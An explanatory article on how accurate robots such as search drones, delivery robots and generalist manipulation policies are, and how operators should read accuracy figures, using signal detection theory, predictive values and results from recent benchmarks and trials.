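# Limited accuracy in robotic systems and how far operators should rely on them

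## Robots, operators and what an accuracy figure means

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result with some independence from the person who uses it. Robots weld car bodies, carry linen around hospitals and fly over forests in search of lost walkers. Most of them work with a person who can check or overrule them, which matters because robots make mistakes. *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* (Giuliani, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often present robots as precise machines that collaborate smoothly with humans, but real robots fail in ways that lead to poor outcomes and misunderstandings.

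Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, asked how far people should rely on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers long before they asked the same about drones, and their vocabulary has carried over. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or can overrule the robot. The aid is the part of the system that gives the operator a judgement, such as an alert, a marked target or a suggested route. In a drone that looks for missing people, the aid is the software that marks a spot in a picture. Engineers mostly call a machine reliable if it does not break down, but in this literature reliability means the share of all the machine's judgements that are correct, so a drone can fly for years without a fault and still have poor reliability.

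### Robots that inform and robots that act

In September 2024 a 64-year-old climber, Nicola Ivaldo, disappeared on Monviso, in the Cottian Alps. The following July, rescuers flew two drones over the mountain and took 2,600 pictures in five hours. Software analyzed the pictures in an afternoon and picked out a cluster of red pixels that turned out to be the dead man's helmet, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*. NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* reports that the software gave the rescuers a series of suspicious spots, which they had to check themselves.

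Some drones do less than this. When two German tourists got stuck on a cliff on the Greek island of Skiathos in November 2025, the drone only collected visual and thermal images. Staff in the control centre analysed them and worked out where the pair were, according to the EU's Civil Protection Knowledge Network (2026).

A delivery robot acts on its own judgements. It decides whether the grey strip ahead is a kerb and drives on, and a person watching from a distance steps in if something goes wrong. By then, a wrong judgement may already have put the robot in the road, whereas an error by the Monviso software only means that somebody looks at a rock.

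Onnasch and Roesler (2020), in *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction*, sort robots partly by this difference. Their eight types of task include information exchange, in which the robot gathers and analyses information and passes it to a human, and transport, in which it moves things. They also sort people by role. A supervisor monitors the robot and gives it instructions, an operator in their narrower sense controls it directly (someone steering a bomb-disposal robot, for example), and a bystander only shares its space, like a hospital visitor avoiding a laundry robot in the corridor. The wider sense of "operator" also includes their supervisor, but not the bystander, who cannot overrule the robot.

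A finer way to describe the division of labour comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who set out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A machine can do much or little of the work at each stage. The two robots then look like this:

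| Stage | Search drone that marks images | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Drone photographs the ground | Robot scans the pavement |
| Analysing it | Software marks spots that may be a person | Software picks out kerbs, cars and pedestrians |
| Choosing an action | Operator decides whether to send a team | Robot decides when to cross |
| Carrying it out | Rescuers go and look | Robot drives |

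Onnasch and Roesler apply the same four stages to robots and suggest grading each as low, medium or high. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* (2023), a review of farm robots, uses the original ten-point scale for the last two stages. At level 4, the robot proposes a decision and the human can choose another. At level 6, the robot gives the human a limited time to veto its decision, then goes ahead. The difference matters a lot when the robot is often wrong, because an inattentive operator lets bad decisions through at level 6, whereas at level 4 the same inattention wastes good proposals.

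Real systems often both inform the operator and act on their own. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which one operator is in charge of several search drones. If a drone's neural network is confident enough that it has seen a target, the drone stops and alerts the operator. If the network is only fairly confident, the drone scans further around the object and sends an alert that expires after a while, so the operator can look if there is time. If the further scan does not raise the network's confidence, the drone dismisses the object. The operator has to approve every suspected target, but the drone has already chosen where to linger and what to dismiss.

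Researchers commonly reduce all this to one number for how autonomous a robot is. Kim, Anthis and Sebo, in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), complain that the field rarely discusses any aspect of autonomy other than the degree to which a robot runs without human intervention. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) makes the same complaint about medical robots. It proposes reporting separately what the robot can sense and execute, what its software can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves the risky steps and is responsible for them.

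The stages also have critics. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, another human-factors researcher, agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what observers see in real workplaces. That is a fair objection to using the stages as a theory of behaviour, but they are still useful for asking where in the chain the machine's error enters and whether a person can still intervene before it has consequences.

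### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an operator's attitude towards a machine, from reliance, which is what the operator does with it, although people use the word "trust" for both. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator relies on a machine when its output determines what the operator does. The operator may act on an alert, which is compliance, or do nothing because no alert has come, which is reliance on silence.

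Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect trust and reliance. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect reliance. Conversely, someone with little trust in a machine may have to rely on it because there is nothing else.

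A questionnaire about trust is an unreliable way to predict what operators will do. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, report that trust and reliance generally rise together but that the strength of the link varies widely. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who asked chatbots health questions, cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of the task changed how much people relied on an AI system without changing how much they trusted it.

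Operators can err by relying on a machine when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley called these errors misuse and disuse in 1997. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds broad agreement across disciplines that misuse, now more commonly called overreliance, is usually unintentional.

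The same people can reject good advice and follow bad advice within the same hour. In one of the experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), an aid advised participants to manoeuvre left or right. They followed its advice on 75.3% of trials when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. Participants could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still made both errors. An average compliance rate would not have shown this, since people who followed all the good advice and little of the bad could produce the same average.

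Even these percentages slightly overstate the machine's influence, because a person who follows its recommendation may have meant to do the same thing anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this point about human-AI experiments in general, noting that agreement with the machine does not show whether its advice changed anything. The more common design now asks participants for their own answer first, then shows them the advice and lets them revise. Of the 22 studies reviewed, 20 used this design. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, so results of this kind may not hold for trained drone crews.

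Calibration is the match between an operator's trust or reliance and what the machine's performance warrants. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities and distrust as trust that falls short of them. They also describe resolution, which is how precisely trust follows changes in capability. If a drone finds four in five people at noon but one in five at dusk, and its operator's trust drops only from seven out of ten to six, the operator's trust has poor resolution.

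Judging reliance case by case can be misleading. An operator who cannot tell which alerts are wrong may have a sensible policy of checking all of them, or of ignoring all of them, and will still commit some misuse or disuse every day. A single wrong outcome therefore does not prove that the operator was badly calibrated. Deciding how much reliance a machine's performance warrants requires knowing how it performs, and a single accuracy figure describes that poorly.

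### The four outcomes of a search

Finding the Monviso helmet was a success, but one success doesn't show how accurate the software is. To judge that, operators need to know how many of the spots it flagged as suspicious held nothing, and how often it misses a helmet that is there. These are the two ways a yes-or-no detector can be wrong. It can also be right in two ways, by flagging an object that is there or by flagging nothing where there is no object.

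Take a search drone that examines 1,000 places, 50 of which hold a target. The drone alerts its operator to 80% of the real targets, and it also alerts the operator to 20% of the places that hold nothing. The numbers are invented, and round for convenience. They come out as follows:

| | Target present | No target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone alerts | 40 hits | 190 false alarms | 230 |
| Drone stays silent | 10 misses | 760 correct silences | 770 |
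| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how often a target is present, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The hit rate is the share of targets that the machine reports, 40 out of 50. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly reports, 190 out of 950. Reliability is the share of all judgements that are correct. The machine correctly reported 40 targets and correctly did not report 760 non-targets, so its reliability is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.

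An operator in the field sees only whether the drone has raised an alert, and needs to know how likely that result is to be right. This probability is called the predictive value, and it is calculated along the table's rows instead of its columns. Of the 230 alerts, 40 are right, so the positive predictive value is 17%. Of the 770 cases without an alert, the drone is right in 760, so the negative predictive value is 98.7%. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this drone as 80% accurate, even though about five out of six alerts are false.

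A detector that never alerted would be right about the 950 empty places and wrong about the 50 targets, so its reliability would be 95%. That is higher than the 80%, yet the detector would be useless. When targets are rare, reliability mostly measures how well the machine does on empty ground, where a detector that never alerts is always right.

The drone's alerts are useful despite the false alarms. Before the flight, the odds that a given place holds a target are 1 to 19. An alert is four times as likely at a target as at an empty place (80% against 20%), so it multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 19, which is the 17% chance. The absence of an alert divides the odds by four, to 1 to 76. An operator who follows up only the alerts checks 230 places instead of 1,000 and, if the checks are accurate, finds 40 of the 50 targets. Whether this is acceptable depends on how demanding each check is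 and how serious it is to miss ten people.

The 98.7% figure also calls for some caution, because it reflects how empty the ground is more than how well the drone detects things. An operator who knew only the base rate and called every place empty would be right 95% of the time. When the drone reports nothing, the figure is less than four percentage points higher. This is still a real improvement, since it cuts the risk per place from 5% to 1.3%.

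Predictive values depend on the base rate, even when the machine stays the same. If the same drone surveys 1,000 places and 500 hold a target, 80% of its alerts are correct. If only five hold a target, it raises 203 alerts, of which four, or about 2%, are correct. Its hit rate, false-alarm rate and 80% reliability are the same in both cases.

Human-factors researchers worked this out for alarms in the 1990s. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that because dangerous conditions are so rare, even a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold often gives mostly false warnings. As a result, they noted, operators often respond slowly or not at all. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed the same for devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false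 alarms. In their account, the people who set alarm thresholds often fail to consider the base rate, and the resulting false alarms lead operators to stop paying attention.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Two drones can differ in how well they distinguish targets from everything else, or in how readily they alert. Hit rate alone cannot separate the two, because a drone that alerted at every location would have a hit rate of 100%.

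Signal detection theory, developed in the 1940s, separates a detector's sensitivity from its criterion. Suppose the drone's software scores every place on how much it resembles a target. Scores for empty places are spread around a low average, scores for targets are spread around a higher one, and the two spreads overlap. The drone alerts whenever a score passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the threshold, which sets how much evidence is needed for an alert.

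Nobody needs to see the scores to work out d′. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula, which needs only the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. For the search drone, d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. A detector with a d′ of 0 is as likely to alert at an empty place as at a target. With a d′ of 1 and a criterion midway between the two averages, it would catch 69% of targets and raise false alarms at 31% of empty places. With a d′ of 3 and the criterion again midway, it would catch 93% of targets and raise false alarms at 7% of empty places.

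Now leave the drone's sensitivity at 1.68 and change only the criterion. Over the same 1,000 places the results come out roughly like this:

| Criterion | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Reliability | Alerts that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 46 | 380 | 62% | 11% | 99.3% |
| Midway | 40 | 190 | 80% | 17% | 98.7% |
| Strict | 26 | 48 | 93% | 35% | 97.4% |
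| Very strict | 9 | 5 | 95% | 64% | 95.8% |
| Never alerts | 0 | 0 | 95% | no alerts | 95.0% |

The drone's ability to tell a person from a bush is the same in the first four rows, but its reliability rises from 62% to 95% as it finds fewer people. The very strict setting gives the highest reliability possible for a detector of this sensitivity, just over 95%, by missing 41 of the 50 targets. A buyer who compared search drones on reliability alone would therefore choose that setting. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate across all possible criteria. Changing the criterion moves the detector along its curve, and only better sensitivity moves it to a higher curve.

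Where should the criterion sit? Signal detection theory has an answer if one can put a price on the errors. Write β for how many times likelier a score exactly at the threshold is to come from a target than from an empty place. If correct judgements cost nothing, Meyer and Kuchar's rule for the best setting reduces to:

β = (1 − base rate) / base rate × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With a base rate of 5%, the first fraction is 19. The midway criterion has a β of 1, so it is the best choice only when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a lost hiker seems even worse than that, so the drone should alert more freely. A ratio of 19 is probably too high if the drone is looking for a lost drone battery. People often choose the criterion without a formula. The operator in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* sets both confidence thresholds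 by hand, based on the area, the available intelligence and their own capabilities.

The usual formula for d′ assumes that both spreads of scores are bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for real detectors. It also fails at extreme rates. Because z(100%) is infinite, a drone that found all six people in a short test would appear to have unlimited sensitivity.

A more practical difficulty is that a real search has no list of 1,000 places. A photograph of a hillside shows a few people, but the background doesn't divide into a definite number of places, so nobody can count how many times the software correctly reported no person. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) tabulates outcomes from real drone flights, but its tables include background only where the software mistook it for a person. This makes it look as if the software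 got all of the background wrong. Without a count of correct rejections, nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate, d′ or reliability.

Engineers who build image detectors therefore report recall, their word for the hit rate, and precision, their word for the positive predictive value. The search drone has a recall of 80% and a precision of 17%. Figures for real systems vary widely. *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* (2025) describes six drones with thermal cameras that followed two people walking through dense forest, with precision and recall both at 92.3%. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) cites anomaly-detection software that had a precision below 3.5% on colour pictures from a police search, taken from about 300 metres above a forest, which means that fewer than one alert in 28 was right.

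Precision, like every predictive value, depends on how many targets the test pictures contain. If every picture has somebody in it, the test leaves out the empty ground that makes up most of a search. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) addresses this by including 4,400 images with no people in them. GLIP, a detector that searches pictures for whatever a line of text names, produced about 21 false detections of people per image at a common threshold, and at least one in every image. Detectors with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly in how many false detections they produce. The number of false alarms per image may be the most informative figure for an operator who has a few thousand pictures to review.

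An accuracy figure also depends on the conditions in which it was measured. In *AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that detects people from the air, every model found more than 74% of the people in clean images. When the testers darkened the images by 4.5 stops, to less than a twentieth of the light, no model found anyone. A drone whose software fails this way raises no alerts, so its operator cannot tell from the alerts whether the ground is empty or the software is missing people. *AegisBench* recommends that developers report recall and precision separately for each condition, such as night, smoke or rain, at the single threshold the system will use in flight.

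### Scoring robots that act

Customers and supervisors judge a delivery robot by how the whole trip turns out, not by its hit rate. Its software must detect kerbs, cars and children, and each detector misses some objects and reports others that aren't there. But the robot runs these detectors continuously and acts on their output at once, and it corrects most errors a moment later, when the camera gets a better view.

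A per-decision accuracy score would mislead operators because errors accumulate. If a robot gets 99% of its important decisions right and a trip involves 50 of them, only about 60% of trips will be free of error, assuming errors are independent. Whether the other 40% end in failure depends on how well the robot recovers, which a per-decision score does not measure.

For robots that act, developers and researchers therefore measure results over a period of work. Common measures are success per attempt, interventions per hour, and the share of distance covered unaided. The roboticists Yanco and Drury proposed a measure of autonomy similar to the last of these, the percentage of time a robot runs without human support. Redfield (2021) includes it in an overview of such schemes. Onnasch and Roesler found this type of percentage hard to apply to actual cases.

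Suppose a delivery robot has a route that is one kilometre long and takes 15 minutes. The route includes one road crossing, ten metres wide, which the robot can never manage, so a remote supervisor drives it across every time. The robot covers 99% of the distance unaided and needs four interventions per hour of driving. Every parcel arrives, but always with help, so the success rate is 100% if assisted deliveries count and zero if they don't. All of these figures are correct, and a company could report whichever suited it.

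A success rate per attempt therefore doesn't show how much help the robot had unless the rules say what help counts. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. *Drones providing live video to dispatch centers during time-critical incidents* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for a drone service that sends video of accidents and fires to emergency dispatchers. Over six months, 169 emergency alerts met the criteria for a flight, but 49 came outside operating hours. The drone took off for 56 of the remaining 120, and weather, airspace restrictions, technical problems and similar obstacles prevented the other 64 flights. Eleven flights ended early because the dispatchers no longer needed them, and the other 45 reached the scene and delivered video. The success rate was therefore 27% of all eligible alerts (45 of 169), 38% of those during operating hours (45 of 120), 80% of flights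 (45 of 56), or 100% of flights that were not called off (45 of 45). The last figure is useful to a buyer judging how well the drone flies, but a dispatcher deciding whether to count on having video should use one of the first two.

Interventions per hour is flawed in a different way, because it reflects the supervisor's behaviour as well as the robot's. Deciding when to step in is itself a detection task. A nervous supervisor raises false alarms by taking over when the robot would have coped, and a distracted one misses errors that need correcting. A falling intervention rate may therefore mean that the robot has improved or that people are watching less closely. A half-second nudge of the steering also counts the same as a rescue from the path of a lorry. The rate depends, too, on which hours the company counts. If the imaginary robot spends half its working day parked at the depot and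 the company includes that time, its four interventions per hour become two.

The share of distance covered unaided counts every metre equally, although the danger and difficulty are concentrated in a few of them. The ten metres the robot cannot cross make up 1% of its route but probably most of the risk. A robot that needed help for ten metres at a random place on an empty footpath would also score 99%, but its supervisor would have to be ready all the time, whereas help at a known crossing can be planned.

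## Why robots are often inaccurate

Many robots now run on a policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", into arm movements. Developers train a generalist policy on recordings of many different jobs, hoping it will manage new ones. Most large tests of these policies take place in simulation, because a computer can run thousands of attempts at once, while tests on a real robot require someone to reset the objects after each attempt.

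Robot policies failed most of their attempts in two simulated benchmarks. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five generalist policies on eight kinds of household task, each in 500 to 1,000 simulated scenes. The highest success rate any policy reached on any task was 26.6%. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on 120 simulated tabletop tasks, ten times each. The best policy, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded 28.0% of the time.

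The simulators probably don't cause most of this inaccuracy. Guru and colleagues kept only scenes that a planning program with access to the simulator's own data could complete, so the simulated arm was capable of the work. They also gathered 295 attempts by real robots to pick objects out of clutter, and the five policies ranked in the same order as in simulation, with a correlation of 0.79. Yang and colleagues found that four of their policies ranked the same way in RoboArena, a test on real robots. Simulation can therefore be used to rank policies, but a policy that scores 28% in simulation may not score 28% on a real table, and a correlation across four or five policies is rough.

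### Poor or partial sensing

A robot cannot respond correctly to something its sensors did not pick up. Darkness caused this problem for the aerial person detectors in *AegisBench*. The drone swarm with thermal cameras was also far more precise than the software that examined colour pictures from a police search. Better sensing probably explains part of that gap, but the swarm also had the easier job of following two people who were definitely there.

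Sometimes a robot's sensors detect an object and then lose sight of it. In one of Guru and colleagues' tasks, two upside-down mugs hang above a surface with a ball under one of them. The mugs drop and hide the ball, and the robot has to lift the right one. The policies keep no record of earlier images, so they cannot tell which mug hides the ball once both have landed, and none succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. The researchers then had a separate model remember and point to the correct mug, and a grasping program lift it. Together they succeeded 28.2% of the time, against 17.3% when the same program lifted a mug at random. A random choice is right half the time, so even perfect memory would have raised success to only about 35%, because the grasping program often failed to lift the chosen mug.

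Moving a robot's camera can reduce its accuracy more than changing the lighting. π0.5 succeeded in at least 90% of attempts at two simple tasks when Yang and colleagues changed the colour and brightness of the light or added shadows. It succeeded in 60% of attempts when they shifted the camera on the robot's wrist and 85% when they shifted the camera beside the table. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that earlier benchmarks also found policies to be usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of objects than to lighting or background. An operator who knocks the wrist camera while cleaning the arm could therefore make the robot much less accurate without noticing.

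### Surroundings unlike the training data

A policy learns from recordings which movements go with which images. If an image is unlike any in the recordings, the policy still produces a movement, but the operator cannot tell from the movement that it is a guess.

In its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the developer X Square Robot measured how much accuracy robot policies lose under unfamiliar conditions. It trained four policies on demonstrations recorded in a plain virtual studio, then tested them on 44 simulated tasks. For the unfamiliar conditions, it varied features such as the lighting, tabletops, objects and their positions. The strongest policy succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones.

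Real rooms are often more cluttered than the scenes in a robot's training data. In Guru and colleagues' tests, the success rate fell by more than half when five or more other objects surrounded the target, compared with none. All five policies had trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robot arms. The researchers had an AI model count the objects in 396 of these recordings, and only 69 had four or more objects close to the target. They suspect that this gap in the data explains most of the failures, more than the design of any policy does. As evidence, they note that three policies of different designs all succeeded in the same 38 of 1,000 scenes, compared with the five or six expected by chance.

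That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would also appear if some scenes were hard for any robot. TiPToP, a system that plans its movements in separate modules, did nearly twice as well as the best generalist policy, but its performance also got much worse in clutter. Whatever the cause, robots that share training data tend to fail in the same places, so one is a poor check on another.

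Tests on a real robot provide better evidence that more data helps. In *WLA³*, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested a policy they had developed at the Chinese company JD. The robot did six tabletop jobs, such as putting a stapler on a shelf and throwing rubbish in a bin. The researchers moved the objects, changed the lighting and laid an unfamiliar tablecloth. The policy succeeded in 81.9% of attempts, against 66.2% for π0.5. When they cut its general training data from 20,000 hours to 5,000 and changed nothing else, its success rate dropped to 57.6%.

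An 81.9% success rate on a real robot is far above anything in the two large simulated tests, but both policies had first trained on demonstrations of these same six jobs. Only the conditions were new. The results for π0.5 show how much such differences matter:

| What π0.5 had to do | Setting | Trained on the job first? | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take an object out of a container | Simulation | No | 0% | Guru and colleagues |
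| Pick an object out of clutter | Simulation | No | 14.1% | Guru and colleagues |
| 120 tabletop tasks | Simulation | No | 28.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| Two simple tasks in changed light | Simulation | No | 90–100% | Yang and colleagues |
| Six tabletop jobs in changed conditions | Real robot | Yes | 66.2% | Liu and colleagues |

None of these figures is π0.5's overall accuracy. A buyer who wants to know how well the policy would work in a particular kitchen has to work out which row that kitchen resembles, and it may not resemble any of them.

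Policies can also improve by practising. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) let policies learn from their own successes and failures across many tasks. Performance also rose on tasks the policies had not practised, and rose more as the practice tasks became more varied. The researchers say that generalist policies are often not reliable enough to deploy and typically need some adaptation first.

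### Instructions matched to the wrong object

A robot can pick up the wrong object even when it perceives everything on the table and moves its arm well. In Guru and colleagues' cluttered scenes, the policies acted on the wrong object about 30% of the time, and this error accounted for almost all of the drop in success that clutter caused.

Some kinds of description are harder for a policy than others. In Yang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in 66% of tasks that involved counting, but in only 24% of those that depended on colour and 21% of those that depended on objects' relative positions. Success also fell, from 28.0% to 15.3%, when the researchers made their standard instructions vaguer for the same tasks.

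Giving a robot more precise instructions does not always make it more accurate. Guru and colleagues asked robots for objects in ways that implied how to hold them. For example, a robot that picks up a mug to give to someone should take it by the handle. The success rate roughly halved when the grip had to be in the right place, and naming the part to hold, as in "pick up the pan by the handle", made almost no difference. The researchers found that the instructions in DROID almost never mention where to grasp an object, so the policies had little chance to learn how to follow such phrases.

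Success rates can hide this kind of error. Yang and colleagues show an attempt in which the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake, yet went on to complete the task. The attempt counts as a success, though someone who wanted to keep the orange might not consider it one.

### Failure in the last stage of a physical task

Yang and colleagues also gave partial credit for milestones within a task, such as grasping an object and holding it over its destination. On the most complex tasks, π0.5 completed only 13.5% of attempts but averaged a score of 0.44 out of 1. They conclude that current policies often partly understand a task and then fail in the final stages.

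Policies often get partway through a long task and stop, but the claim that they usually fail just before the end is exaggerated. A finished attempt scores 1, so the unfinished attempts at long tasks must have averaged about 0.35, which means they typically reached around a third of the milestones. On the simple tasks, the same calculation gives about 0.13 for unfinished attempts, so most of those went wrong near the start.

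Physical contact still causes late failures. A camera can show where a sponge cake is, but not how much force a gripper needs to hold it without dropping or breaking it. Tests in simulation probably understate the problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out cloth, cables and bags and includes few tasks that require precise force. Such objects and tasks are common in real shops.

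### Rare events and a day in a Shanghai shop

At 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT put six of its G2 robots, humanoids on wheels, to work in a convenience store in Shanghai. They worked for 24 hours while the shop stayed open to customers and the company broadcast everything live. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) gives the company's totals:

| Robot's job | Tasks completed | Company's verdict |
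|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 | Passed |
| Fetching and handing over goods | 369 | Passed |
| Checking and restocking shelves | 277 | Failed |
| Making coffee | 147 | Passed |
| Clearing tables | 128 | Failed |
| Serving hot food | 126 | Passed |

The total of 1,730 tasks isn't a success rate, because it leaves out failed attempts. Two-fifths of the tasks were greetings, which are hard to get wrong. Ren Guanghui, a vice president at AGIBOT's research centre, told Gasgoo that the company also tracked first-attempt success and how often humans took over, and those figures would be far more useful to a shopkeeper.

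Passing did not depend on accuracy either. The host judged the robots on time on duty, number of services, performance across four shifts and customer ratings, according to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet that followed the whole broadcast. The hot-food robot passed even though it occasionally dropped a corn cob.

*机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, describes how the robots coped with some of the disruption people caused, putting goods back in place after customers deliberately muddled the shelves and finding a way around people who blocked an aisle. One robot dropped a piece of cake because it gripped with the wrong force, then adjusted its gripper and tried again.

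InternetUA's *У Китаї шість роботів замінили працівників магазину на добу* (2026) reports that a full rubbish bin blocked the table-clearing robot's planned path. Instead of moving the bin, the robot left its route, rolled out of the shop and did not return to its post. The restocking robot failed to detect and replace goods as they sold.

A robot's training data contains few examples of any particular rare event, such as a full bin in the wrong place, a child sitting in the aisle, or a delivery of crisps in a new kind of bag. But there are so many possible rare events that one happens nearly every day.

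Short tests seldom reveal such events. Liao and colleagues note that researchers usually try a policy fewer than 15 times per task. A failure that occurs once in 200 attempts has only about a 7% chance of appearing in a test of 15. The robots in the Shanghai shop averaged 288 tasks each in a day, and at that pace each would fail this way more than once a day. Small tests also give imprecise estimates of how often common failures occur. A robot that succeeds in 12 of 15 attempts scores 80%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%.

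Liao and colleagues used a statistical model to choose each new combination of object position, table height and camera view, picking those where its predictions of the robot's performance were least certain. They checked this method against 2,331 trials on a real robot, and it typically needed 20 to 40% fewer trials than random testing. The method is good for mapping the effects of factors that somebody has thought to list, but it would not have found an unlisted one such as the bin.

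### Errors that accumulate over steps

Long jobs give a robot more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
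| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

To complete a 50-step job without error 99% of the time, a robot would need to get 99.98% of steps right. As expected, Yang and colleagues found in simulation that success fell as tasks involved more steps. The one exception they report is π0.5, whose success rate rose at seven steps on a task that involved putting cubes and blocks in a bin.

The steps in a real task are not independent, which can make accuracy worse or better. One error often leads to another. A robot that knocks over a cup may never have learned how to deal with a fallen one because, as Liao and colleagues point out, the demonstrations it trained on typically show only successes. Problems can also spread between robots. Ren told Gasgoo that a robot restocking a shelf might block the place where another has to pick something up, and that one delay can hold up a series of deliveries.

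However, more jobs are free of error when errors cluster in difficult situations. Suppose a robot still gets 99% of all steps right, but all its errors occur in one job out of ten. At least 90% of its 50-step jobs will then be free of error, rather than 60%. An operator who can recognise the difficult jobs in advance could do them by hand.

The best way to keep errors from accumulating is for the robot to detect and correct them, as in the small example of the cake in Shanghai. If a robot with 99% accuracy per step corrects nine out of ten of its errors, it performs as if it had 99.9% accuracy, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 60.5% to 95.1%.

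Recovery depends on noticing the error, though, and software is not yet good at that. Guru and colleagues had four AI models classify videos of robots trying to pick objects out of clutter, labeling each attempt as a success or one of four kinds of failure. The best model was right 51.6% of the time on average. Some models reported that the gripper had tried to grasp an object when it had touched nothing. The models would probably do better if they only had to detect whether an attempt worked, rather than choose among five outcomes. Even so, a robot that relied on one of them to check its work would sometimes carry on as though it were holding something when it wasn't.

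### Where robots succeed 99% of the time

About four months before the shop trial, AGIBOT ran a similar broadcast from a factory in Nanchang, where its robots worked on a production line for tablet computers. AGIBOT (2026) reports that they performed 64,828 tasks over six days with a success rate of 99.99%. This is the company's own figure, and its announcement does not define a successful task or say whether a second try counts. If the figure covers all the tasks, six or seven failed. Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* instead applies the same percentage to the inspection of more than 17,000 tablets, which would mean about two failures. By either count the robots were extremely accurate, and over far more attempts than most research tests include.

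They were also G2 robots, the model AGIBOT later used in the shop, but their work was very different. According to Yicai Global, they picked tablets off a conveyor belt and put them into testing machines. The belt brought each tablet to the robot, so the robot did not have to search for it, and nobody gave ambiguous instructions or asked for something else halfway through. Each cycle had few steps, so errors had little chance to accumulate. The robots had also worked on a secondary line in the same factory since the previous December, which gave engineers months to find and fix the less common faults.

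AGIBOT has given different accounts of how controlled the factory test was. In June, the company stressed that materials, people and equipment moved around the robots and that a real factory "is not a stage". In November, Ren explained the choice of a shop for the next test by describing factories as relatively fixed settings, where a robot that perfects one repetitive motion can mostly meet the required standard. Both descriptions can be true, because a live production line is less predictable than a laboratory demonstration but much more predictable than a shop with customers in it.

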